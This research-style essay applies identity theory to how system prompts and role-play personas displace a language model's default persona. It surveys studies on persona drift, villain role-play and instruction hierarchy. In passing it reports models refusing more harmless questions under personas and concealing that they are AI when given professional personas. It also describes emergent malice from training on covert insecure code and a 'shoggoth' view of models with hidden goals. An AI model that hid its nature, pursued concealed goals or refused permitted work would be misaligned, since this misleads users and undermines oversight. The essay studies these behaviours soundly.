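The default persona should therefore predict a model's replies mainly when the instructions leave much of the reply open. Suppose one model is blunt by default and another gushes. If a user shows both a poem and asks what they think, their replies should differ a lot. If the system prompt restricts them to listing spelling mistakes, their lists should be nearly the same.

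The third premise holds for a different reason than its counterpart for people. An employee who ignores a call about a burst pipe may lose his job, but a model faces no penalty during a conversation for ignoring its system prompt. It follows instructions mostly because its developer rewarded that during training. How closed a situation is for a model therefore depends on how clearly the text calls for one role. A guest who can't tell whether a picnic is a party or work may still be penalized for guessing wrong, whereas an unclear system prompt gives the default persona more influence. In this respect the analogy is closer to Mischel's situational strength than to Stryker's argument.

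### Related work on language models

Nobody appears to have applied the claim about open and closed situations, or the idea of situational strength, to language models. The four premises are inferred from research on people.

Researchers have used other parts of Stryker's theory, though. In *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) built characters from separate identities. They trained a small add-on to the model Llama 2 for each of ten personality identities, such as low agreeableness, and each of three professions (artist, doctor and programmer). A user switches on the identities a character should have, and the program blends those and ignores the rest. This works much like the formula for Ann and Bob with admission weights of only 0 or 1.

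They also ran what they call an open situation test. Each character talked anonymously in one of eight scenarios, and ChatGPT then guessed the character's identities from the conversation. It recognized the profession about 14% of the time, compared with 5% when the same Llama 2 model was given only a prompt. They called the situation "open" because the conversation could go in many directions. The researchers had already chosen the identities, so they measured how well a model expressed them rather than which one it would act on if it had a choice.

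Others have borrowed from personality psychology. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) notes that models can express the same personality prompt quite differently in different contexts, and explains this with a theory that treats a trait as a spread of momentary states around an average. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) uses a later theory by Mischel and Yuichi Shoda to adjust a model's personality to the situation. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the role a model played in a dialogue gave it an apparent personality even when the prompt named no traits. Most of this work is about how models express an assigned personality, whereas the argument here is about how much of the default persona survives when somebody assigns something else.

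*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that a persona prompt can change a model's self-descriptions on a questionnaire without changing its behavior in specific situations to match. Researchers who want to know a model's default persona should therefore examine its behavior as well as its self-descriptions.

### From an empty prompt to a ship's captain

The default persona should best predict a model's behavior when there is no system prompt. For example, if a user writes that her landlord won't return her deposit, the model will respond with the mix of advice, caution and sympathy that its developer trained it to give.

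But even with an empty system prompt, the situation isn't fully open. The chat format still signals that an assistant should answer, and the user supplies the matching role, as a patient does for a nurse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows what can happen without the format. Given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" as bare text, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem. In another case, a user's whole message to Claude Opus 4.5 was a template placeholder, and the model replied with many lines of code.

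The default persona may predict replies in an empty chat for the same reason the worker identity predicts behavior in a meeting, which is that the setting calls for that role. A system prompt that let the model choose whether to answer as itself, as Clara or as a captain would be more like the free afternoon.

Suppose the airline's system prompt names the model Clara, limits it to billing and sets out the refund rules. Clara is still a polite assistant, so her role and the default persona usually call for the same reply. If a customer asks why the airline charged him twice, we couldn't tell from the answer which of the two produced it. They diverge when he asks for a birthday poem, which the default persona would write and Clara should decline. The system prompt probably doesn't cover a customer who needs a refund because her father has died. The refund rules determine how much she gets back,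 but the default persona should affect whether and how Clara offers condolences. If two airlines used the same prompt with different models, their chatbots should handle refunds similarly but differ more in how they treat bereaved customers.

The default persona should predict much less of a model's behavior when the prompt describes a fictional character in detail. Suppose a user writes two pages about Captain Morrow, who smuggles brandy in 1790, lies to customs officers and distrusts anyone who can read. The default persona should predict almost nothing about the captain's vocabulary or opinions, but it may still predict what he won't do, such as explain how to make a real poison. Sun and colleagues found that a 2023 version of ChatGPT was worse than their own system at playing unpleasant personalities, and they blamed its ethical restrictions.

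The length of an instruction is a poor guide to how much it closes the situation. "You are Hamlet" has only three words, but it brings in a whole character that the model learned in training. Ten pages of refund rules may leave the character almost entirely open. If a user asks a model only to talk like a pirate, the stock pirate of films and novels may fill the gaps, so that little of the default persona shows. An instruction is thin only if it leaves a lot undecided even when combined with what the model learned about the role in training.

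### What companies may change

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave in any role, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from OpenAI to the companies that build on its models, and then to users. An airline can turn the model into Clara, and a customer can turn Clara into a captain if the airline allows it, but neither can override OpenAI's rules.

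OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version is based on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, strengthening people's ability to act for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules, so tone now depends more on what users prefer. The new version also bars models from evading monitoring, correction or shutdown. The Spec covers both ChatGPT and the models that other companies build on, so all of this should apply to Clara and the captain too.

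OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The default persona should matter most in those situations, according to the fourth premise.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the Spec now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". In identity theory, "assistant" names a role and "GPT" names the holder of that role, so the new wording makes it easier to speak of GPT in the role of Clara. The new wording probably changes little in practice. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the Spec and found them similar philosophically and practically.

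Anthropic's constitution sets some absolute limits. For example, Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes another rule, that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona". The wording implies that Claude may take on another name and personality. Anthropic also wants Claude to have a secure sense of self, partly because this may affect its judgment and safety.

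Both companies let a model's name, manner and tasks vary but want certain values to stay the same. Identity theorists similarly distinguish role identities from person identities, as with the students at the pep rally. A system prompt may replace the default persona's job and manner without changing its honesty. If so, the second premise is too simple, because one instruction can close a situation for some parts of the default persona and not for others.

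These rules describe what the developers want. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In Stryker's terms, a written rule is an expectation attached to a role, and it becomes part of an identity only if training leads the model to act on it. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, which training draws out.

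### When a user breaks off the scene

Suppose a user has been talking to Captain Morrow for an hour and then writes, "Stop for a moment. Am I really talking to a machine?" Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should tell her that it is an AI. If it does, the explanation depends partly on who set up the scene.

If the user wrote the captain's description herself, she suspends her own instruction by asking the question. This makes the situation more open, and the default persona returns, much as a conference speaker can talk as a grandfather when asked a question over coffee. But if a company put the captain in the system prompt and ordered the model never to leave the role, the user can't cancel that order. If the model still answers honestly, the default persona has emerged despite a closed situation, as an extremely salient identity sometimes does in people.

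The developer may also have trained this one answer so thoroughly that it appears in any role, whether or not the rest of the default persona does. A researcher could check by breaking off the scene with a different sincere question, such as whether to take a job in another city. If a careful assistant answers that question too, the default persona probably produced both replies. If the captain advises her to stow away on the next ship but admits to being a machine whenever she asks, training has probably tied the admission to that specific question.

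The rule also depends on whether the user is asking sincerely. Within the story, a customs officer may accuse the captain of being a clockwork man, and the user who wrote that line wants him to deny it. Someone who types the same words in distress may really want to know whether they are talking to a machine. The model has only the text to distinguish the two cases, so it can break the rule by misreading the user, even if its default persona is very strong.

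### A model has no friends to lose

Stryker traced salience to commitment, but a model has no social ties. If the airline replaces Clara tomorrow, she won't lose touch with anyone.

*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) proposes writing relationships and commitments into a character's description, with a core that stays the same across situations. This may well affect the replies. For example, Clara may defer more to her supervisor if the description says she has admired him for ten years. But that sentence is just another instruction, and Clara would not miss him if the airline deleted it.

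Memory comes a little closer. According to KIberblick, the new Model Spec has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. If a model has access to a year of conversations with a user who treats it as a patient tutor, that record should make it more likely to act as a tutor next time. But if the record disappeared, the loss would be mainly the user's.

The objection rules out the first half of Stryker's theory, in which ties produce salience, but not the second, in which salience predicts behavior. The fourth premise requires only a stable tendency, wherever it comes from. In models it comes from training, which researchers can vary much more easily than a person's friendships. They could train several copies of a model on the same persona for different lengths of time and see how much of the persona remains under the same system prompt.

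Marks and colleagues report that a model trained to slip insecure code into its answers to ordinary requests tends to become malicious in unrelated conversations too. The same training does not have this effect when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. As with Carla's conduct in meetings, behavior that the situation demanded is weak evidence of character, and training on it seems to change the default persona much less.

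### Roles the model never held

In Stryker's theory, a situation selects among identities that a person already has. A free afternoon won't turn a man who has never played golf into a golfer. A role-play instruction, however, seems to create something like a new identity, since Captain Morrow didn't exist until the user described him.

The formula for Ann and Bob can't represent this, because an admission weight can make an existing identity less likely to appear but can't add a new one. If the captain's salience is 0, his chance of appearing is 0 whatever his admission weight, as long as at least one other character can appear.

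Marks and colleagues' account suggests a way around this. In the first stage of training, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and other AI systems, by learning to predict text of every kind. The captain would then be a new combination of familiar material, with a very small weight instead of none. Say the default persona has a weight of 100 and the captain 0.1. Without instructions, the captain would appear in about one conversation in a thousand. For him to appear 99% of the time, the user's description would have to reduce the default persona's admission weight to about 0.00001, far below the 0.02 that the parent identity had in Ann's work meeting.

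A more natural approach is to treat the text as evidence about who is speaking. The formula then becomes Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Salience is the probability of each character before any text appears, and the admission weight is the probability of the text if that character is speaking. Suppose each paragraph of the scene is ten times as probable coming from the captain as from the assistant. The odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the captain, are even after three paragraphs, and reach 100 to 1 in his favor after five.

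A long role-play scene could gradually close a situation for a model without anyone adding an instruction, whereas a work meeting is about as closed after five minutes as after an hour. Real models won't follow Bayes' rule exactly, because after training them to predict text, developers train them to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

### Who plays the captain?

Stryker assumed that one person holds all the identities in a hierarchy. For example, a woman who attends a meeting as a worker and leaves it as a mother is the same person throughout. When a language model role-plays a captain, researchers disagree about whether the assistant is playing the captain or has been replaced by him.

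*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, gave an early answer. They distinguished the simulator, which is the language model and the procedure that draws text from it, from the characters it produces. They thought it wrong to attribute beliefs or goals to the system itself, although a character can convincingly seem to have them. On their account, the assistant is one such character, and so is whatever appears when a user coaxes a chatbot into making threats. They called this "role-play all the way down". On this view, the captain would replace the assistant, and there would be nobody behind either. Shanahan and his colleagues added that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once a chatbot can do things like send email.

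Marks and colleagues cite this work and claim no originality for their main idea. They put more emphasis on the later stage of training, which in their view refines one particular character, the assistant, until its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They are unsure whether anything else in the model has goals, and they describe several possibilities. Extended to the captain, these lead to different predictions:

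| View | What happens when a user asks for the captain | What the default persona should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system: the model simulates characters and has no goals of its own | The model simulates the captain instead of the assistant | Little, unless the assistant's traits leak into other characters |
| Router: training also produces a simple mechanism for choosing characters | The mechanism switches to the captain | Little about the captain, although training may predict when he appears |
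| Actor: one character plays another | The assistant plays the captain | What the captain refuses to do, and when he drops the role |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster: the model has alien goals and uses characters as masks | The same hidden agent plays both | Little in extreme cases, when the hidden goals could take over |

It can be very hard to tell from a reply which of these is happening. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate someone who knows about the Games and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is telling the truth. Similarly, when Captain Morrow says he has never heard of airplanes, the model is simulating either an assistant who is pretending or a man from 1790 who is being honest.

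One experiment suggests that the replacement isn't complete. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task the model prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model typically treated the two results as about equally likely across many variants of the test. The assistant's preferences affected the user's words, so they could presumably affect a captain's words too. But someone who holds the operating system view can explain this as a leak, and Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles which view is right.

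In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter doubted the model itself, arguing that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Since most insecure code comes from careless programmers, the commenter argued, it would also have seemed to fit if training on such code had left AI models harmless. One author replied that the code in the experiment looked malicious, and mentioned an AI model trained to use outdated bird names that then began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. The commenter admitted that this was harder to explain away, but still thought that surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

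Another commenter expected the distinction between the assistant and the model to break down as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. If that happens, a single entity may come to hold both the assistant and captain identities, as Stryker assumed a person holds several, though that entity might not resemble any character in the training text.

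## Experiments on instructions that replace a model's default persona

In experiments, a model's default persona has often still mattered under strong instructions. If such instructions made the default irrelevant, a model that has read two pages about Captain Morrow would still reply as Morrow after a hundred messages. It would lie to customs officers as readily as he would, and its choices would match his character as closely as its descriptions of itself do. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly on models released in 2025 and 2026.

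### Does a persona last through a long conversation?

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues put an instruction in the system prompt, let the conversation run, and then asked a probe question to check whether the model still followed it. If the instruction was to reply in French, a short program measured how much of the answer was in French. To test an instruction to be very happy, they asked the model to describe a disappointing experience. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) discusses several possible causes, including that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows.

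Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven newer models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system prompt assigned each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or the spaceship computer HAL 9000, and told it to stay in character even if someone asked whether it was an AI. Half of the conversations were interviews about the character's life, and the other half were ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at several points and asked the same test questions each time.

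Persona fidelity fell in both kinds of conversation, and further when users asked for ordinary help. The models' personality scores became less like the character's and more like their own scores without a persona. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a character's replies from the default's. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. These losses occurred even though every conversation was well within the length the models could process.

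One change, however, took the models further from their default. As the interviews went on, they refused more harmless questions, though even at the start they refused more of these than they did without a persona.

Ordinary requests may weaken a character faster because they usually come from people using an assistant. Someone who asks for a shortbread recipe is acting as a user, the role that matches the default persona's role as assistant. The decline in the interviews is harder to explain. If the model treated the text only as evidence about who is speaking, as in the calculation about Captain Morrow, a hundred answers from Lestat should have strengthened the Lestat persona. Perhaps a few early answers sounded slightly like the assistant, and the model then treated them as evidence that the assistant was speaking.

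Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, compared models' reports about themselves with ratings by observer models. They tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked them to play people with many, some or few symptoms of ADHD. A fourth condition assigned no persona. The model filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself three times during an 18-turn conversation. The three models named above also acted as the observers, rating the symptoms shown in each conversation. Both scales ran from 0 to 36.

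The models' self-descriptions barely changed between turn 6 and turn 18, but the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the personas with many symptoms and by 2.4 points for those with some. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this decline. For the strongest persona, the ratings fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and by only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The observers also agreed with one another less as the conversations got longer, so the later ratings are less reliable.

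The default persona can drift as well. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models from 10 organizations through long coding sessions without an assigned persona. Some moved away from their usual assistant manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. A single reminder largely restored the usual manner. Researchers testing whether an assigned persona is fading into the default therefore have to measure the default at the same point in the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this by also running every conversation without a persona.

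These results fit the claim much better at the start of a conversation than at its hundredth round. By then the system prompt is unchanged, but the situation is less closed.

### When the role conflicts with the default

Playing a villain is a good test of whether instructions can replace a model's default persona, because developers train models to be honest and considerate. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 800 character portrayals from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models a description of the character and the scene. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, o3 and GLM-4.6. Another model scored each performance, starting at 5, subtracting points for behavior that didn't fit the character, and adding a small bonus for longer dialogues.

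The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish but not outright malicious. In one scene, two fantasy rulers try to manipulate each other. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense conversation full of hints, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the rulers insult and threaten each other without making them cunning.

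Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit and manipulation. The results by character trait support this only partly. The average penalty was larger for negative traits than for positive ones (3.41 points against 3.16), and "deceitful" had one of the largest penalties for villains, at 3.54. But the penalty for "loyal" was 3.74 when a villain had the trait, and 3.43 even for moral paragons. No safety rule discourages loyalty, so some characters may just be harder to write. Comparing each model with its version from before safety training would help separate the two explanations.

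In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the persona from the default more directly. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and let models play the characters from there. Whenever a character faced a choice with consequences, they also asked what the same model would do without the character's personality, relationships and goals, keeping only the character's name, location and memories of events. A judge model then placed both actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line, for example by theft or threats.

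At about three choices in four, the model without the persona already did something the persona would accept. An observer could learn as little from these choices as from a refund that both Clara and the default persona would handle in the same way. The remaining choices are more informative:

| Model | Default already fit the persona | Persona prevailed when the default did not fit | Character crossed a line when the persona called for it |
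|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 59% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% | 36% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74% | 60% | 87% |

With five of the six models, the persona prevailed more than half the time but far from always (third column), so detailed instructions did not make the default irrelevant. The models also tended to be cautious. Only 7 of the 240 replayed stories ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original authors resolved the central conflict. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but with all six models she neither accepts nor refuses.

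The story itself also had a strong influence. When a persona called for crossing a line, the characters did so 80% of the time, but the models without the persona also did so 66% of the time. Those models were already in a fairly closed situation, because they had been given the character's name, past and predicament. A model's default behavior in an ordinary chat might differ more from the characters' behavior than this comparison suggests. A model can also choose differently on two runs with the same text, so chance may account for some of the changes that seem to come from the persona.

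A conflict over honesty about being an AI gave a different result. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models to explain where their expertise came from. With no persona, or with an explicit AI assistant persona, they revealed that they were AI systems in more than 99% of replies. With a professional persona, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial advisor, the figure fell to 36%. (The questions did not directly ask whether the model was an AI, so this is a weaker test than the one in Anthropic's rule about sincere questions.)

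A short instruction removed a very stable part of the default most of the time, which fits the claim. But the same model could disclose the truth far more often as a financial advisor than as a neurosurgeon, in some cases by 55 to 69 percentage points. Without a persona, nearly every reply disclosed the truth, so the models could hardly differ. The empty system prompt was therefore a closed situation for this behavior, and the professional personas made it open.

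### What models say about themselves and what they do

The studies by Luz de Araujo and colleagues and by Yi and colleagues mostly measured how well replies suited a character. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) asked whether a persona also changes decisions. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Each model answered a personality questionnaire and a set of moral dilemmas, both with and without an instruction to be agreeable. The models answered each dilemma twice, the second time after reading that the user disagreed. Agreeable people tend to give in to others, so models told to be agreeable should have changed their answers more often.

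Han and colleagues then tried to tell from a model's answers alone whether it had been given the agreeable persona. This was easy with the questionnaires, where each standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness added about 4 to the log odds that the model had the persona. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much the model gave in to the user changed the log odds by between −0.05 and 0.32, depending on the persona's wording. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on risk-taking in a card game.

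This result seems to fit the claim, although the instruction changed the model's self-description and left most of its behavior alone. A list of adjectives is a strong instruction only for a questionnaire. "You are kind and cooperative" almost dictates the answer to "Are you considerate?" but leaves open what to do when a user disagrees about a moral dilemma. An agreeable person might change her answer, or might kindly explain why she won't. According to the claim, the default should matter in that disagreement, and it apparently did.

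A fairer test would use a persona that specifies the behavior. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) cites recent findings that questions about a specific action predict models' behavior better than measures of broad traits do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses such questions, asking about a particular policy in a particular context. Each persona in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* combines an attitude toward risk with a statement of what the agent intends to do when a choice is risky. The personas don't mention the game that the agents then play, so the agents still have to apply the intention to a new case.

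The wording of the task may matter more than the wording of the persona. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites work in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behavior than the persona did. Only personas whose words corresponded to actions had effects that carried over from one story to another. Researchers judging how closed a situation is therefore have to consider the user's request as well as the system prompt. "You are a cautious investor" constrains the model's behavior more when the user asks how much to put into a risky fund than when she asks for a bedtime story.

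People also change from one moment to the next. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts in which more than 70% of the variation in trait-related behavior was within individuals. Models given personas did not reproduce the changes that came with context. If this is typical, a model may keep some of a persona's traits too constant across contexts and fail to hold to others. Captain Morrow might be equally gruff with a customs officer and his own daughter, yet decline to cheat either of them.

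### Where the default sits inside a model

The researchers in all of these experiments inferred the default persona from replies. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internals anyone can inspect. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role, as well as answers from the default assistant.

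Averaging the activations for a role gives one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models, consultants, reviewers and similar professionals were at one end, and ghosts, bards and other fantastic or dramatic characters were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. They gave the name "Assistant Axis" to the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

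They also changed the model's position on the axis by altering its activations. When they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After they moved it away from the assistant end of the axis, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years' experience as a software developer. Position on the axis therefore affects how completely the model takes on a role, as well as reflecting which role it is playing.

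This supports the idea that models have a default persona, which instructions can displace by different amounts. For roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, the three models typically followed the instruction but still identified themselves as AI. Models given professional personas in the disclosure experiment more often concealed that they were AI, perhaps because that experiment used different models and included questions about expertise rather than names. In either case, an instruction such as "You are a lawyer" can determine the subject of a reply without determining which identity the model claims.

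Conversations also moved the models along the axis, even without a system prompt. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in coding, writing, therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for practical help, but moved away from it when users talked about painful feelings or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

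That result may help explain why the Lestat persona faded faster when users asked for travel plans, since practical tasks keep a model close to its default persona. It also suggests that a user could bring the assistant back during a role-play by asking for a checklist. The request is like the medical question at dinner that makes a mother start talking as a physician. It changes which identity is active, even though the earlier instruction still stands.

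How far a model moves from its default persona is a poor guide to what replaces it. Qwen moved about equally far from the assistant when it played an angel and when it played a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the default, Llama and Gemma turned mystical and theatrical, while Qwen often invented a human life for itself. Different models may therefore replace the default with different things, at least when researchers push them away from it without giving them a detailed character to play.

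*Many Are My Names* (2026) found smaller components of a model's activity that shift it between the assistant and role-play. Some also shift it between answering a user and telling a story, so playing a captain may partly use the same components as writing about one. This fits the view that the model simulates characters, but it doesn't rule out the view that the assistant is playing the captain.

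### When the system prompt and the user disagree

A system prompt can close a situation only if the model follows it when the user wants something else. Researchers call the order of priority among sources of instructions the instruction hierarchy. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested this hierarchy with pairs of simple, contradictory rules, such as answering only in English or only in French. Putting one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message did not reliably determine which one the model followed.

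Such failures do not necessarily mean that the default persona has returned. If the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, a model that answers in French has followed the user's instruction. But *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that some tests examine whether models favor certain kinds of rules regardless of who gives them. If the company and the user ask for different languages, and the model answers in English no matter which of them asked for it, its own tendency has decided the conflict. A salience hierarchy might similarly decide what a nurse does when her manager and union threaten her with equal penalties.

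Other tests cover more than two messages. *IHEval* (2025) includes earlier parts of the conversation and tool outputs, and uses programs to check the answers. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) also varies how explicit the instructions are, pairing weak or strong system prompts with weak or strong user requests. It counts refusals and mixed answers separately from answers that follow one side. This is useful because a mixed answer, such as a French sentence followed by an English translation, may show a default habit of trying to please everyone.

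These tests concern languages, formats and tasks more than characters, so they don't show how much of the default persona remains when a model follows a company's instructions. They do challenge the premise that models mostly follow those instructions. A company that wants its model to keep acting as Clara has to worry about persuasive customers as well as the model's default persona.

### Do instructions make different models more alike?

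If a strong instruction makes the default irrelevant, models with different defaults should behave more alike once they receive the same instruction. The first experiment in *Stable Personas* comes closest to checking this. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked the seven models to describe a workday and fill in the ADHD questionnaire, over 50 separate runs per condition. The spread below is the standard deviation across all the models and runs:

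| Persona | Spread of self-descriptions | Spread of observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 1.75 |
| Few symptoms | 1.51 | 1.88 |
| Some symptoms | 3.99 | 3.82 |
| Many symptoms | 2.59 | 2.71 |

The self-descriptions fit the prediction, since every persona reduced the differences between models, and the two extreme personas reduced them most. The observers' ratings do not fit it, because the models differed least without a persona. However, the average rating without a persona was only 2.2 out of 36. Hardly any model wrote about forgetfulness or restlessness unless the researchers had asked for it, so there was little room for differences.

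Comparing the personas with each other avoids this problem. "Some symptoms" is vaguer than "many symptoms" and leaves more for the model to decide. With the vaguer persona, observers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 10.0 and GPT 5.1 an average of 18.6, a gap of 8.6. With the more extreme persona, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 16.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 22.3, a gap of 5.8. The claim predicts this difference, although the gaps also include variation between runs of the same model and between three wordings of each persona.

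In the observers' ratings, the persona accounted for 89.5% of the total variation and the choice of model for only 2.6%. But the researchers had deliberately chosen personas at opposite ends of the scale. The persona would have accounted for much less of the variation if they had compared personas whose symptom counts differed only slightly.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They built a small social network in which five models, including gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small, wrote posts and commented on one another's. Each account's persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. When four models took part at once, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona only 5.6%. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per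 post when Magistral wrote for it than when gpt-oss did.

From the wording of the posts, Roytburg and Ippolito could identify the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks because there were many more personas than models. Guessing would have been right about 2% of the time for the persona and about 20% of the time for the five models, so both left clear traces in the wording. The personas also mostly specified subjects and style, which gave a model a voice to imitate without determining what it would post.

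*Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) found the same combination. A program recognized the model behind an answer 88% of the time and the persona 10% of the time. But giving models the same persona increased the relative agreement between them on 82 of 100 prompts. A persona instruction can therefore make models' answers more similar while leaving the models easy to tell apart.

Models also differ in how much a persona affects them. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the persona explained about half of the variation in several language features of Qwen3-4B's answers, but only 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. The rest was variation between answers from the same persona. The same instruction can therefore close a situation more for one model than for another.

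### A direct test

A direct test would first measure each model's default, then give all the models the same series of increasingly detailed instructions. Bluntness about bad poems would be a suitable trait because most developers want their models to be both honest and kind, so the defaults should differ without all sitting at one end of the scale. The researchers would show each model 50 poems with an empty system prompt and score its replies from 0 (pure flattery) to 10 (brutal). They would score replies instead of asking the models how blunt they are because self-descriptions predict behavior poorly.

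Suppose one model scores 8 and another scores 2. Both then comment on new poems as Edith, the editor of a poetry magazine. The last column assumes that the three instructions remove 20%, 50% and 90% of the difference between the defaults:

| Instruction | What the system prompt contains | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6 points |
| Role | Edith's name and job | 4.8 points |
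| Role and manner | Also that she is frank but never cruel | 3 points |
| Detailed character | Two pages on Edith, with her verdicts on a dozen poems | 0.6 points |

The researchers would have to establish how strong each instruction is before they see any replies. They could show each instruction and a poem to a group of people and ask how blunt Edith's reply should be. The more closely the group agrees, the more closed the situation.

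Detecting a small gap between two models' average scores takes many replies. If replies from the same model vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 50 independent replies per model would give the gap a standard error of 0.3, and a gap of 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 replies per model, the standard error would be 0.15.

With only eight models, a correlation between default bluntness and Edith's bluntness has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The researchers could add 20 or more copies of one open model, each trained to a different level of bluntness. This would also show whether default bluntness causes the difference in Edith's bluntness, because the copies would otherwise be nearly identical.

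Researchers should report how much of a one-point difference in default bluntness between models remains under each instruction. A correlation alone could mislead them because it might stay the same even if an instruction halved every difference between the models, just as the correlation stayed the same when the nurses halved their overtime.

Having the models play two more characters alongside Edith would help distinguish a persistent default from poor acting. Victor harshly criticizes every poem, and Rose finds something to love in each one. If the default persists, the blunt model should play Victor well but be too harsh as Rose, and the flattering model should play Rose well but be too kind as Victor. A model that is bad at playing characters should play both badly. *Too Good to be Bad* could not make this distinction because it compared only models trained to be considerate.

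The researchers should also repeat the measurements after 20 and 100 messages, in conversations about poetry and in conversations full of practical requests. The findings on long conversations suggest that the gap between the models would widen again, especially after practical requests. In open models, the researchers could use Lu and colleagues' method to check whether each model moves back toward the assistant as the gap changes.

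Bluntness is mostly about manner, so the test also needs choices. Edith could decide whether to publish a friend's weak poem, or, in another version, the poet could ask her to invent a favorable review. The default persona might disappear from her tone but still influence whether she agrees to lie. Before they start, the researchers should state what result would count against the claim. For example, half of the difference between the models might remain even with two pages of instructions that readers had all understood in the same way.
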